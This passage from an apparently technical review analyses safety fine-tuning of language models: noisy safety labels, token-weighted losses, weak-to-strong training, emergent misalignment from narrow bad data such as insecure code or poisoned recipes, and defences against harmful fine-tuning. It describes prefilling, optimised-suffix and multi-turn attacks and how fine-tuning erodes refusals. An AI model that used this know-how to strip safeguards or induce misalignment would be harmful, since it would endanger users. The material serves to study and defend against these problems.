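The figure for the Harmless data is misleading for another reason. Its annotators picked the more harmful of two replies, but the audit treated each choice as if they had separately labelled one conversation "harmful" and the other "harmless". By the audit's estimate, about half of those labels were wrong, which is no better than chance. When Zhu and colleagues kept the conversations in pairs, the algorithm flagged only 5.4% of them. This matters for SFT because the better of two answers can still be a bad one to imitate. According to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), annotators judged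 45% of the preferred answers in BeaverTails to be harmful.

In *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), three human auditors reviewed the disputed labels in samples from two datasets. They unanimously overturned 22 of the 150 labels sampled from BeaverTails (about 15%) and 39 of the 270 from ToxicChat (about 14%). They didn't review the undisputed labels, which may contain more errors. The BeaverTails figure is twice the share that the 2023 audit corrected, but close to that audit's statistical estimate of 11% to 15% for each class.

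By contrast, the reviewers for *ATBench* (2026), a collection of 1,000 records of AI agents at work, changed only five safe-or-unsafe verdicts, though automatic filters had already removed many obvious mistakes. But they corrected 165 more detailed labels, such as the type of failure, in 129 of the unsafe records.

### When people disagree about what is safe

Some contested labels aren't mistakes. For *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 104 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, in which users had tried to provoke a chatbot. Just over 60% of the ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". The majority disagreed with an in-house safety expert on 34% of the conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" on 30% of all the conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. Ordinary requests would probably divide people less, since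 these conversations were adversarial and "unsafe" also covered political bias and brand endorsements.

Most datasets have only a few ratings per item, so the rule for combining them can strongly affect the final label. BeaverTails includes the same question and answer three times, each with a different worker's label. *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (2025) counts such an item as unsafe if any worker did. For Aegis 2.0, *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (2025) takes the majority label and treats ties as unsafe. If three raters each have an independent 33% chance of choosing "unsafe", the first rule marks the item unsafe 70% of the time and the second does so 25% of the time.

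Suppose the dataset has many similar borderline requests, and a third of the recorded replies open with "Sorry" while the rest open with "Here". With one-hot targets and the standard loss, the model learns to refuse a third of the time, at random. A user who asks three times has a 96% chance of getting at least one answer.

A soft label would put the raters' split into every example, with a target of 0.67 for "Here" and 0.33 for "Sorry". This leads to the same probabilities, but it also works for a request that appears only once, where a one-hot target would push the model entirely toward one reply. However, the soft label covers only the first token, after which the two replies diverge and each needs its own targets. Neither kind of label teaches a compromise, such as giving general information without the dangerous details, unless someone writes that answer.

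A model trained with DFT would eventually open every reply with "Here", the more common label. That makes the model consistent, but if the minority label reflects the experts' judgement, DFT removes the caution the developers wanted.

### When the model rarely refuses

Suppose the correct, undisputed label is a refusal, but the model gives its first token a probability of only 0.02. The standard loss has a gradient of magnitude 0.98 on that token's logit. DFT multiplies this gradient by the token's probability, which shrinks it fiftyfold to 0.0196.

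Once a reply has begun with "Sorry, I", the rest of the refusal is easy to predict, so its later tokens might each have a probability of about 0.90.

| Token in the refusal | p_y | Gradient, standard loss | Gradient, DFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.0196 |
| Typical later token | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Under the standard loss, the gradient on the opening of a refusal is about ten times as large as the gradient on a later token, but under DFT it is only about a fifth as large. Adam doesn't remove this difference between tokens, so DFT mostly teaches the model to finish refusals, even though the model rarely starts one.

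The gap narrows as the refusal becomes more likely, because DFT's weight rises with the refusal's probability. If there are only two possible openings and training updates their logits directly with a step size of 0.1, the refusal reaches a probability of 0.50 after about 24 updates with the standard loss and about 285 with DFT.

Disagreement between labels makes the initial delay worse. If 60% of the examples refuse and 40% answer, the average push toward refusal starts at 0.58 with the standard loss. With DFT it starts at 0.0039, about 150 times smaller, because the pushes from the two kinds of example nearly cancel out.

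The same calculation applies to a harmful opening with a probability of 0.02. DFT slows the learning of new harmful and new safe behaviour equally, because p_y measures how familiar a token is to the model, not how desirable it is.

### Giving more weight to refusals

W-DOOR, from Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, gives more weight to the tokens in a refusal that a safer model favours:

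w = (safe_y / ref_y)^(1/τ)

Here safe_y is the label's probability under a model with earlier safety training, ref_y is its probability under the original model, and τ is 5 in the main experiments. If the safety-trained model gives "cannot" a probability of 0.64 and the original gives it 0.02, the ratio is 32 and the weight is 2, whereas DFT's initial weight would be 0.02.

Each training example contains a harmful request, the first few tokens of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. These examples prepare the model for prefilling attacks, in which an attacker writes the start of a harmful reply and lets the model continue.

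A second term trains on the harmful answers themselves and pushes their tokens down. With r for a harmful token's current probability divided by its original probability, this loss is

(2/β) log(1 + r^β)

Its gradient equals that of the standard loss with a weight of −2r^β / (1 + r^β). The weight starts at −1. With β = 0.5, the setting in the experiments, it shrinks to −0.18 once the token is a hundred times less likely than at the start. This loss can't fall below zero, so it lowers the token's probability less and less strongly, unlike a loss with a constant weight of −1. A third term trains the model on ordinary helpful answers to preserve its other abilities.

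The table gives results for Llama-3-8B. The middle columns show the percentage of attacks that succeeded, and the last shows how often the model refused questions from XSTest, a test of excessive refusal. DOOR is W-DOOR without the token weights.

| Training | Prefilling | Optimised suffix (GCG) | Multi-turn | XSTest refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.7 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 40.9 |
| Standard loss on refusals | 7.1 | 14.3 | 51.1 | 39.6 |
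| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 48.9 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 44.7 | 44.0 |

Most of the protection against prefilling comes from using the standard loss with suitable examples. Adding token weights to DOOR lowered the success rate of prefilling attacks by another two points and that of multi-turn attacks by four, but it didn't help against suffix attacks, and refusals on XSTest rose by three points. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the weights had a larger effect on multi-turn attacks, whose success rate fell from 52.5% to 34.7%.

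W-DOOR also depends on the safer model correctly indicating which tokens should get more weight. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a model trained with DPO, although they found that DPO made the original model less likely to refuse after a harmful opening. If the safer model has that problem, the formula gives refusal tokens less weight instead of more. In their examples, the weights emphasised words such as "cannot" only when the data included harmful openings.

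### Teaching a model from its own safer answers

A model may behave safely in one language but rarely in another. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on harmful requests in ten languages. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on average, but 95% in Swahili. SFT on English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali reduced the average to 17%, but it didn't help in Swahili, and in Javanese the success rate rose from 20% to 36%.

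The method uses the same model as both teacher and student. The student receives only the request, for example in Bengali. The teacher also receives an English version of the request and an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. Training moves the student's predictions toward the teacher's without using any recorded answers, while the teacher's parameters stay frozen.

Each position has the weight

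w = (1 − H / log 32) × (1 − s)

where H is the entropy of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to 1, and s is the student's probability for the teacher's top token. The weight is highest when the teacher is confident and the student gives the teacher's choice little probability. Suppose the teacher gives the opening of a refusal 0.97 and three other tokens 0.01 each. If the student gives the opening 0.02, the weight is 0.93, and if the student already gives it 0.95, the weight is 0.05. The software then rescales the weights to average 1 over the reply. In a reply of 100 tokens where only the opening is unfamiliar, this would raise its weight to about 16.

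The choice of divergence partly works against this. Qin and colleagues minimise the reverse KL divergence, KL(p‖T), where p is the student's distribution and T is the teacher's. Its gradient on a token's logit is

p_k × (log(p_k / T_k) − KL(p‖T))

The factor p_k makes the gradient small when the student rarely refuses. In a two-token version of the example, reverse KL gives a gradient of −0.14 on the refusal before weighting, whereas cross-entropy toward the teacher would give −0.95. The weights partly offset this reduction.

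Qin and colleagues report that their method achieves better safety than SFT and preference-based methods across several models, and that it gives higher weights to safety-critical tokens than to others. But neither part of the weight measures safety, so tokens on which the student and teacher disagree about Bengali grammar also get high weights. The teacher can pass on only the judgement it already has in English, including any tendency to refuse harmless requests.

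### Uneven results in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so safety examples for them usually contain both. *Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared three such datasets, all with standard SFT. It also tried reinforcement learning on the prompts from one dataset, STAR-1, using a separate model to score the answers. The table shows results on AttaQ, a safety test scored from 0 to 1, and on the AIME 2024 maths competition.

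| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: AttaQ | AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B: AttaQ | AIME 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.37 | 46.30 | 0.73 | 74.22 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 46.88 | 0.78 | 74.69 |
| SFT on R2D-R1 | 0.56 | 39.64 | 0.75 | 60.05 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 42.60 | 0.49 | 67.60 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 49.53 | 0.81 | 75.16 |

The same loss produced very different results depending on the data. Training on SafeChain, a dataset meant to improve safety, made Qwen3-8B much less safe. Jia and colleagues suspect that noisy or loosely filtered examples were responsible, but they didn't count the errors. The comparison also doesn't isolate data quality, because they trained for five passes on STAR-1 but only one on the other two datasets, which were larger and damaged reasoning when training ran longer.

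Training on STAR-1 raised the DeepSeek model's AttaQ score by 0.39, but raised the score of Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview, which has a different architecture, by only 0.02. The authors attribute the difference to familiarity. STAR-1 contains answers from DeepSeek-R1, and the DeepSeek-based model gave the dataset's less likely tokens a higher average log-probability than Granite did. This explanation is plausible, but Granite also started with a higher score, and comparing two models can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of their other differences. If familiarity matters this much under the standard loss, DFT would probably widen the gap.

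Jia and colleagues also measured the entropy of the DeepSeek model's predictions at words such as "wait" and "alternatively". On maths problems it was 3.12 bits before training, 2.73 after SFT on STAR-1 and 3.00 after reinforcement learning. They link the lower entropy after SFT to weaker reasoning. SFT on STAR-1 slightly raised the model's AIME scores, which doesn't support that link, but it lowered the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 49.24 to 47.54.

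### Labels from a weaker model

Labels can also come from a supervisor that knows less than the model it trains. Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this by fine-tuning strong models on labels from weaker ones. They measured how much of the gap to training on correct labels the strong model recovered:

gap recovered = (strong model with weak labels − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

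If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model would score 90% with correct labels, a score of 75% recovers half the gap.

To stop the strong model from copying its supervisor's mistakes, they added an auxiliary confidence loss. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (2024) writes the combined loss as

(1 − γ) × CE(weak label, p) + γ × CE(hardened prediction, p)

The hardened prediction is a one-hot distribution on the strong model's own preferred answer. For yes-or-no questions, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) defines it with a threshold, so the answer is "yes" whenever its probability exceeds, say, 0.5. A small change in the logits usually leaves the hardened prediction unchanged, so it acts as a constant in the gradient, and the rule Q = p − g gives

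Q = (1 − γ) × weak label + γ × hardened prediction

This is the same target as in the version of bootstrapping that mixes in the model's top token, with a trust of 1 − γ in the weak label.

Suppose the strong model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.80 and the weak label is "harmless". With γ = 0.6, the target for "harmful" is 0.60. Training on this example alone lowers the probability to 0.60, so the strong model keeps its answer with less confidence. With γ = 0.4, the target is 0.40, so the probability falls until it crosses 0.5. The hardened prediction then switches to "harmless", the whole target agrees with the weak label, and the strong model learns to copy it. When trained on a single example, the strong model can keep its answer despite a wrong label only if γ is above 0.5.

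Wrong labels do less harm when the model trains on groups of similar questions. If 30% of the weak labels in a group are wrong, a model that starts with the right answer settles at a probability of 0.82 for that answer with γ = 0.4, compared with 0.70 under the standard loss. Even if 60% are wrong, it settles at 0.64. But with 60% wrong, a model that starts with the wrong answer gives the right one a probability of only 0.24, below the 0.40 it would reach under the standard loss. The loss favours the answer the strong model already gives more probability, so it helps only when that answer is better than the label.

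The *Bayesian* paper describes γ as rising linearly from zero during training. This lets the strong model learn the task from the weak labels before it relies more on its own answers. But if training on the weak labels turns a correct answer into a wrong one while γ is still small, the confidence term will later reinforce the mistake.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. In the example with scores of 60% and 90%, the student's score would rise from 67.5% to 84%. Burns and colleagues also found that the student imitated the supervisor's errors less. In some settings, though, the loss barely helped or made performance worse.

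*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) later tested the confidence loss on CAI-Harmless, a dataset about harmless behaviour, using GPT-2 models, which are very old and small. The loss improved results only slightly, much less than before. Its weight was 0.2, which is too low for a model to keep its original prediction when an isolated example has a wrong label.

Reversing the cross-entropy worked better. The reversed loss is −Σ_k p_k log W_k, where p is the strong model's predicted distribution and W is the weak model's. It gives uncertain weak labels little influence over a confident strong model, even when the strong model is wrong. If the strong model gives "harmful" a probability of 0.90 and the weak model gives it 0.40, the gradient on the "harmful" logit is 0.50 with the standard cross-entropy and 0.036 with the reversed version.

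## Protecting safety when the training data is misaligned

A model that refuses harmful requests can lose that behaviour when someone fine-tunes it for another purpose. The problem is most pressing for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples, because the company chooses the loss but not the data. The examples may be openly harmful or subtly wrong, and even harmless ones can weaken refusals.

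### Bad data, and harmless data that does damage

Fine-tuning a model on bad examples from one narrow area can make it behave badly on unrelated prompts, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) credit the discovery to Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to write code with hidden security flaws, after which it suggested self-harm in reply to everyday questions. Kaczér's team reproduced the effect with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After training on subtly bad legal advice, 25% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned, up from 0.08%. After training on insecure code, only 4% were.

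It is less clear how much bad data a model can tolerate. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about coding, finance, health or law, of which between 10% and 90% were correct. The sharp drop with just 10% wrong data, mentioned earlier, comes from the paper's conclusion, but its results section describes the effects of 10% to 25% wrong data as insignificant. According to its graphs, moral alignment suffered noticeably only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and mixtures of good and bad code didn't affect it at all. The paper recommends at least 50% correct data, but this is a rough guide based on one old model.

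Tests that ask only general questions can also miss misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on ordinary recipes mixed with fish recipes that contained a poisonous ingredient. With 10%, 20% or 30% poisoned recipes, the models gave no misaligned answers to general questions. They gave some when a question involved fish or the sea, and did so more often when the share of poisoned recipes was larger. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some harmful examples cause more misalignment than others, so the percentage of harmful examples is not enough to predict how much misalignment a dataset will cause.

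Harmless data can do similar damage to refusals. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned safe models on small amounts of ordinary data. Models that had refused almost every harmful request then answered many of them, over 80% in the worst case, while accuracy on science questions fell by only about 10%. Randomly chosen examples did about as much harm as examples selected for conflicting with safety, so filtering out the conflicting examples would not have solved the problem.

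The damage seems to be shallow, however. Guo and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model still had a signal for refusal, but a signal for compliance outweighed it in the last layers. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusals.

### A limit on the first few tokens

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) argues that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. In the paper's tests, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened 96% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of Llama 2, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 69% of the requests, but to only 2% when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot". Fine-tuning on harmful answers also changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens. A safe model assigns low probability to the opening tokens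 of a harmful answer, so those tokens have the largest gradients under the standard loss.

Their defence compares the label's current probability with its probability under the original safe model, ref_y:

loss = −(2/β) log σ(β log(p_y / ref_y)),  where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

With r = p_y/ref_y, this becomes (2/β) log(1 + r^(−β)). Its slope with respect to p_y is −2 / ((1 + r^β) p_y), and multiplying by −p_y gives the token weight:

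w = 2 / (1 + r^β)

At the start of fine-tuning, r is 1, so the weight is 1 for any β and the first update is the same as in standard SFT. After that, the weight falls as the label becomes more likely. The next table shows this for a harmful token that had a probability of 0.02 under the safe model.

| Current probability | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | DFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
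| 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.003 | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The model therefore almost stops learning from the second to fifth tokens once the label is ten times as likely as it was before fine-tuning, but it learns from later tokens nearly as fast as in standard SFT.

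The implied target gives weight w to the label and 1 − w to the current model's predictions. The loss uses only the safe model's probability for the label, ref_y, so it can slow a change but doesn't restore the safe model's other predictions. Because w never reaches zero, the label's probability still approaches 1 with enough training on a single example.

| Fine-tuning data and measure | Llama-2-7B-Chat: standard loss | Constrained loss | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT: standard loss | Constrained loss |
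| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful answers: harmful requests answered | 88.9 | 4.6 | 81.6 | 1.9 |
| Dialogue summaries: harmful requests answered | 23.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| School maths: harmful requests answered | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| School maths: accuracy | 41.7 | 37.4 | 63.3 | 63.6 |

These results are impressive for such a simple change, but later tests were less favourable. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025), Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reached only 8% accuracy on school maths with the constrained loss, compared with 35% with the standard loss. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained four models on maths data mixed with 10% harmful examples. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the constrained loss lowered maths accuracy from 82% to 56%, and the model still complied with 80% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety test. On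 Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, it slightly raised maths accuracy, but the models still complied with 79% and 43% of the harmful requests, respectively.

A fixed limit on the first five positions slows the learning of a harmless new answer format as much as it slows the learning of a harmful opening. It also does little about harmful content that starts later in the reply.

### Trust from a safety classifier

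*Shape it Up!* describes a more flexible method, dynamic safety shaping. It uses a guardrail, a model trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. The guardrail reads each training answer one segment at a time and gives a probability V that the answer so far is safe. Every token in the segment then has the loss

V × (−log p_y) + (1 − V) × λ KL(p‖ref)

where ref is the original safe model. In a clearly safe segment this is the standard loss. In a clearly unsafe one, only the pull toward the safe model remains.

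The KL term has no gradient at the first update, so label trust starts at V, with the current model as the residual. Unlike p_y, V is a judgement about safety, so a refusal and a harmful opening can have very different trust even if the model assigns them the same low probability.

As the model moves away from ref, the KL term starts to oppose further movement. Suppose only two openings are possible, the safe model gives the harmful one a probability of 0.02, and λ is 1. Training on a harmful label then settles where V = (1 − V) × p_y × (log-odds of p_y − log-odds of 0.02), where p_y is the final probability of the harmful opening. That probability is about 0.05 when V = 0.05, and 0.32 when the guardrail is uncertain and V = 0.5. If the guardrail fails to detect the harm and V = 0.9, it reaches 0.99. The method therefore works fairly well when the guardrail is uncertain about a harmful label,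 but not when it wrongly gives the label a high V.

The experiments compared the method with removing every example the guardrail flagged. One dataset was entirely harmful. The other mixed maths, harmful and trusted safe examples in a ratio of 9:1:1. The safety score is the percentage of safe replies to harmful requests in the AdvBench test set. The original model scored 90.19.

| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | Harmful data: safety | Mixed data: safety | Mixed data: maths accuracy |
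| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard loss | 3.27 | 89.50 | 34.95 |
| Qi and colleagues' loss | 51.54 | 77.50 | 7.96 |
| Removing flagged examples | 79.23 | 94.23 | 35.56 |
| Dynamic safety shaping | 89.42 | 97.50 | 35.10 |

In the mixed data, one safe example for every harmful one was enough for the standard loss to score 89.50, so the choice of loss mattered much less. Shaping helped most when the guardrail was weak. In the first setting, switching from a guardrail that missed 3% of harmful examples to one that missed 18% lowered safety by 23 points with filtering but only 4 with shaping. Filtering trains on every token in an example the guardrail fails to flag, while shaping can still reduce trust in the example's worst segments.

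The paper also proves an upper limit on the harmfulness of the trained model:

harm ≤ harm of the safe model + √(2ε) + δ

Here ε is the average KL divergence from the safe model over whole answers, and δ is the guardrail's worst miss rate. The inequality is correct, but it isn't evidence for this loss, because Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives the tighter limit √(ε/2) for any fine-tuned model, even without a guardrail. The paper's limit stops being informative once ε reaches 0.5, since it then allows harm to rise by 100 percentage points. A 200-token answer reaches that total with a divergence of only 0.0025 per token.

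### Protecting some tokens and dropping others

Wang and colleagues' method, PACT, keeps full trust in every label and adds a KL penalty that covers only 50 "safety tokens". The researchers chose the tokens whose average probability on refusals of harmful requests rose most between a base model and its safe version. The top ten include "I", "cannot", "provide" and a comma. Raising the logits of these 50 tokens in a base model cut its compliance with harmful requests from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising 50 random tokens made no real difference.

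The penalty takes the reference model's probabilities for the safety tokens, gives extra weight to those that rose most, and rescales the result to sum to 1. The paper doesn't make clear whether it rescales the trained model's probabilities too. If it does, the gradient on a safety token k is

λ × (p_k / P − s_k)

where P is the total probability of the safety tokens and s is the rescaled reference. This controls the proportions among the safety tokens but not their total. Suppose the only two safety tokens are "Sorry" and "I", with s at 0.7 and 0.3. A model that gives "Here" 0.98, "Sorry" 0.014 and "I" 0.006 has no penalty gradient, even though it has almost stopped refusing.

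If the trained model's probabilities are not rescaled, the penalty is cross-entropy toward a distribution containing only safety tokens. At the paper's setting of λ = 3, three-quarters of the target probability would be on words such as "cannot" at every position, even in the middle of a calculation. PACT reached 81% accuracy on school maths with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so it seems much more likely that the probabilities are rescaled. If so, PACT's protection must come largely from changes in shared parameters.

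With 10% harmful data, PACT reduced that model's compliance on HarmBench from 94.5% under the standard loss to 29.5%. The model's rate before fine-tuning was 7%. Llama-3.1-8B went from 87% to 0%. A further experiment, on news classification, added PACT's components one at a time:

| Penalty | HarmBench compliance | Task accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KL on the full vocabulary | 73.0 | 89.3 |
| KL on safety tokens only | 69.0 | 88.5 |
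| + extra weight on the most important tokens | 51.5 | 89.2 |
| + reference predictions made without the prompt | 10.5 | 88.7 |
| + less use of these predictions later in the reply | 13.5 | 89.1 |

Restricting the penalty to safety tokens, the idea in the paper's title, accounts for only four points. By far the largest gain came from a better residual. The reference model predicts each token from the recorded text before it, so after several words of a harmful answer, even a safe model tends to predict more harmful text. Dynamic safety shaping has the same weakness, because its reference model also reads the harmful text. To get a safer standard of comparison, Wang and colleagues mix in predictions that their reference model makes without seeing the user's request.

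Dropping a token from the loss is simpler. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, train two extra models, one on harmful answers and one on good examples of the intended task. Their method, TOSS, scores each token by

score = log(probability under the harmful model / probability under the task model)

A token with probabilities of 0.60 and 0.02 scores 3.4, and a token with equal probabilities under both models scores 0. TOSS ranks all the tokens in the dataset by score and drops a fixed share from the top. A dropped token has a trust of 0, with the current model as the residual, and every other token has a trust of 1. Because the share is fixed, TOSS drops tokens even from a clean dataset and keeps some harmful ones if they exceed that share. It also does nothing to pull the model back toward safety.

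Li and colleagues first tried dropping the first five tokens of every answer. This made the model safer but worse at its task, because the opening of a good answer often contains something worth learning. They also found that later tokens could make the model less safe, sometimes even when the words looked harmless. *Antibody* (2026) instead weights whole examples, giving less weight to those that look harmful, so it can't separate the useful parts of a mixed answer from the harmful parts.

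*TAME* (2026) provides the best evidence that individual tokens matter for emergent misalignment. It excluded the 40% of tokens most closely linked to emergent misalignment from the loss, and the rate of misaligned answers fell from 8.6% to 0.4% for a Llama model and from 4.5% to 0.1% for a Qwen model. Excluding a random 40% instead gave rates of 8.0% and 6.4%, so the benefit didn't come from training on fewer tokens.

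### Would DFT protect a safe model?

No one seems to have published an experiment that trains a safe model on harmful answers with DFT or any other confidence-scaled loss and then measures its safety, so any protective effect has only been predicted from the formula.

The prediction is plausible for openly harmful data, because DFT is as slow to learn an unlikely harmful opening as an unlikely refusal. But as the opening becomes more likely, DFT's weight rises, whereas the weight in Qi and colleagues' loss falls, as the first table shows. If updates at other positions make the harmful opening more likely, DFT learns it faster.

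Subtly wrong data is a harder case, because bad medical advice in fluent prose consists mostly of likely words, which DFT weights heavily. In earlier experiments, DFT also moved the model further from the original than standard SFT did, which is a bad sign for safety even when the data is harmless.

### What a KL penalty prevents, and what it costs

Kaczér and colleagues tested a KL penalty on all tokens, with λ = 0.1, as a defence against emergent misalignment. They compared it with several other defences, including mixing in 5% ordinary, helpful examples. They left out refusals and chose examples to which deliberately misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than a safe model did. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first on general questions and then on questions in the same area as the bad training data.

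| Training data | General: no defence | KL penalty | Added examples | Same area: no defence | KL penalty | Added examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 51.60 | 25.69 | 52.80 |
| Legal | 25.29 | 2.21 | 0.79 | 22.73 | 8.73 | 21.73 |
| Medical | 19.75 | 1.58 | 1.48 | 51.73 | 35.77 | 52.35 |
| Security | 26.25 | 2.04 | 1.26 | 16.83 | 6.57 | 18.23 |

The penalty removed over 90% of the misalignment on general questions in every case. It also made the model learn less of the bad advice. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback, because a customer may legitimately want unusual behaviour in one narrow area, but it is an advantage for a company that only wants to keep bad advice out. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* mentions other work in which a KL term prevented the general misbehaviour while still allowing the narrow kind, so how much the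 penalty limits the narrow behaviour probably depends on the set-up.

The KL penalty almost entirely prevented models from learning a harmless task that conflicted with what they already knew. Kaczér and colleagues invented algebra problems in which the symbols for adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing swap meanings. Models trained with standard SFT solved between 30% and 38% of them, depending on the difficulty level, while models trained with the KL penalty solved 0% or 1%. The penalty did not hurt performance on ordinary algebra or on questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. Accuracy on the Faroese questions was 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it.

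The stationary point doesn't predict such a complete failure. With λ = 0.1, a label that starts at a probability of 0.001 should end above 0.90 with either direction of the KL divergence, so a ten-token answer would be right at least 39% of the time. Training may have stopped long before the stationary point, or the software may scale the penalty differently from the formula. The scores also come from single runs. Still, they show that a penalty that looks weak in the formula can block a new skill entirely.

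### Safety lost outside the training data

The implied target Q covers only the positions in the training data, but training toward it also affects other prompts through shared parameters, as in Ren and Sutherland's analysis of a single update. For example, a KL penalty on bad legal advice changed how the model answered general questions, even though it included no targets for them. Harmless data can therefore weaken refusals even when all its targets are good.

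Checking that the first update barely affects safety may not be enough to avoid this, as *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains. Suppose a model has two parameters, u for the new task and v for safety, both starting at 0, and a fine-tuning loss of −u − cuv. At the start, the gradient is −1 for u and 0 for v, so only u changes. After a short training time t, u has grown to about t, the gradient for v is about −ct, and v has moved to about ct²/2. If the damage to safety is proportional to v², it grows with t⁴, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

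Springer and colleagues prove a similar result for language models under what they call the Alignment Instability Condition. This condition requires that safety depend strongly on a few directions in parameter space, that the first fine-tuning gradient almost avoid those directions, and that the gradient turn toward them as training proceeds. The proof also assumes that the original model already gives exactly the desired distribution of safe responses, though an appendix relaxes this. The proof treats training as a smooth path of tiny gradient steps and applies only near the start of that path.

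They describe the loss of safety as inevitable under these conditions, but this depends on the gradient turning toward the sensitive directions, which they assume and don't measure. Measuring it in a large model would take too much computation. They did confirm that safety is concentrated in a few directions, and they scored how far fine-tuning had moved two small models along them. After full fine-tuning, the score was clearly higher for most of the datasets that had made the models more harmful, with one exception. With LoRA, it didn't track harmfulness well. Calculating the score requires the finished weight changes, so a developer can use it as a warning before safety testing but not before training.

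The theory is a good reason to doubt defences that check only the first gradient. It doesn't show that fine-tuning on harmless data will always make a model unsafe. A model can also lose safety in simpler ways, for example when the first update already affects refusals.

A more direct remedy is to add safety prompts to the training, so that the loss has targets there too. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared several such methods with penalties on the user's own data. The most successful, Dark Experience Replay, stores the safe model's logits on a set of harmful requests and refusals. During fine-tuning it adds

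λ × (sum of squared differences between the current and stored logits)

The stationary point of this term is the safe model's distribution, and the term places no trust in a one-hot label. As with z-loss, no target distribution accounts for part of its gradient. Across three tasks and three model families, Dark Experience Replay protected safety better than the other methods, whether the user data was harmless or partly harmful. The models still learned their tasks. The models tested, such as LLaMA-2-7B, are now old.

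Replayed prompts are only a sample, and limiting the average loss on them does not protect every prompt. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proves that a model can stay within a limit on the average rise in safety loss while getting worse on a substantial share of the prompts. For example, a limit of 0.1 allows the loss to rise by 1 on one prompt in ten if it stays the same on the rest, which makes the recorded refusal 2.7 times less likely on the affected prompts.
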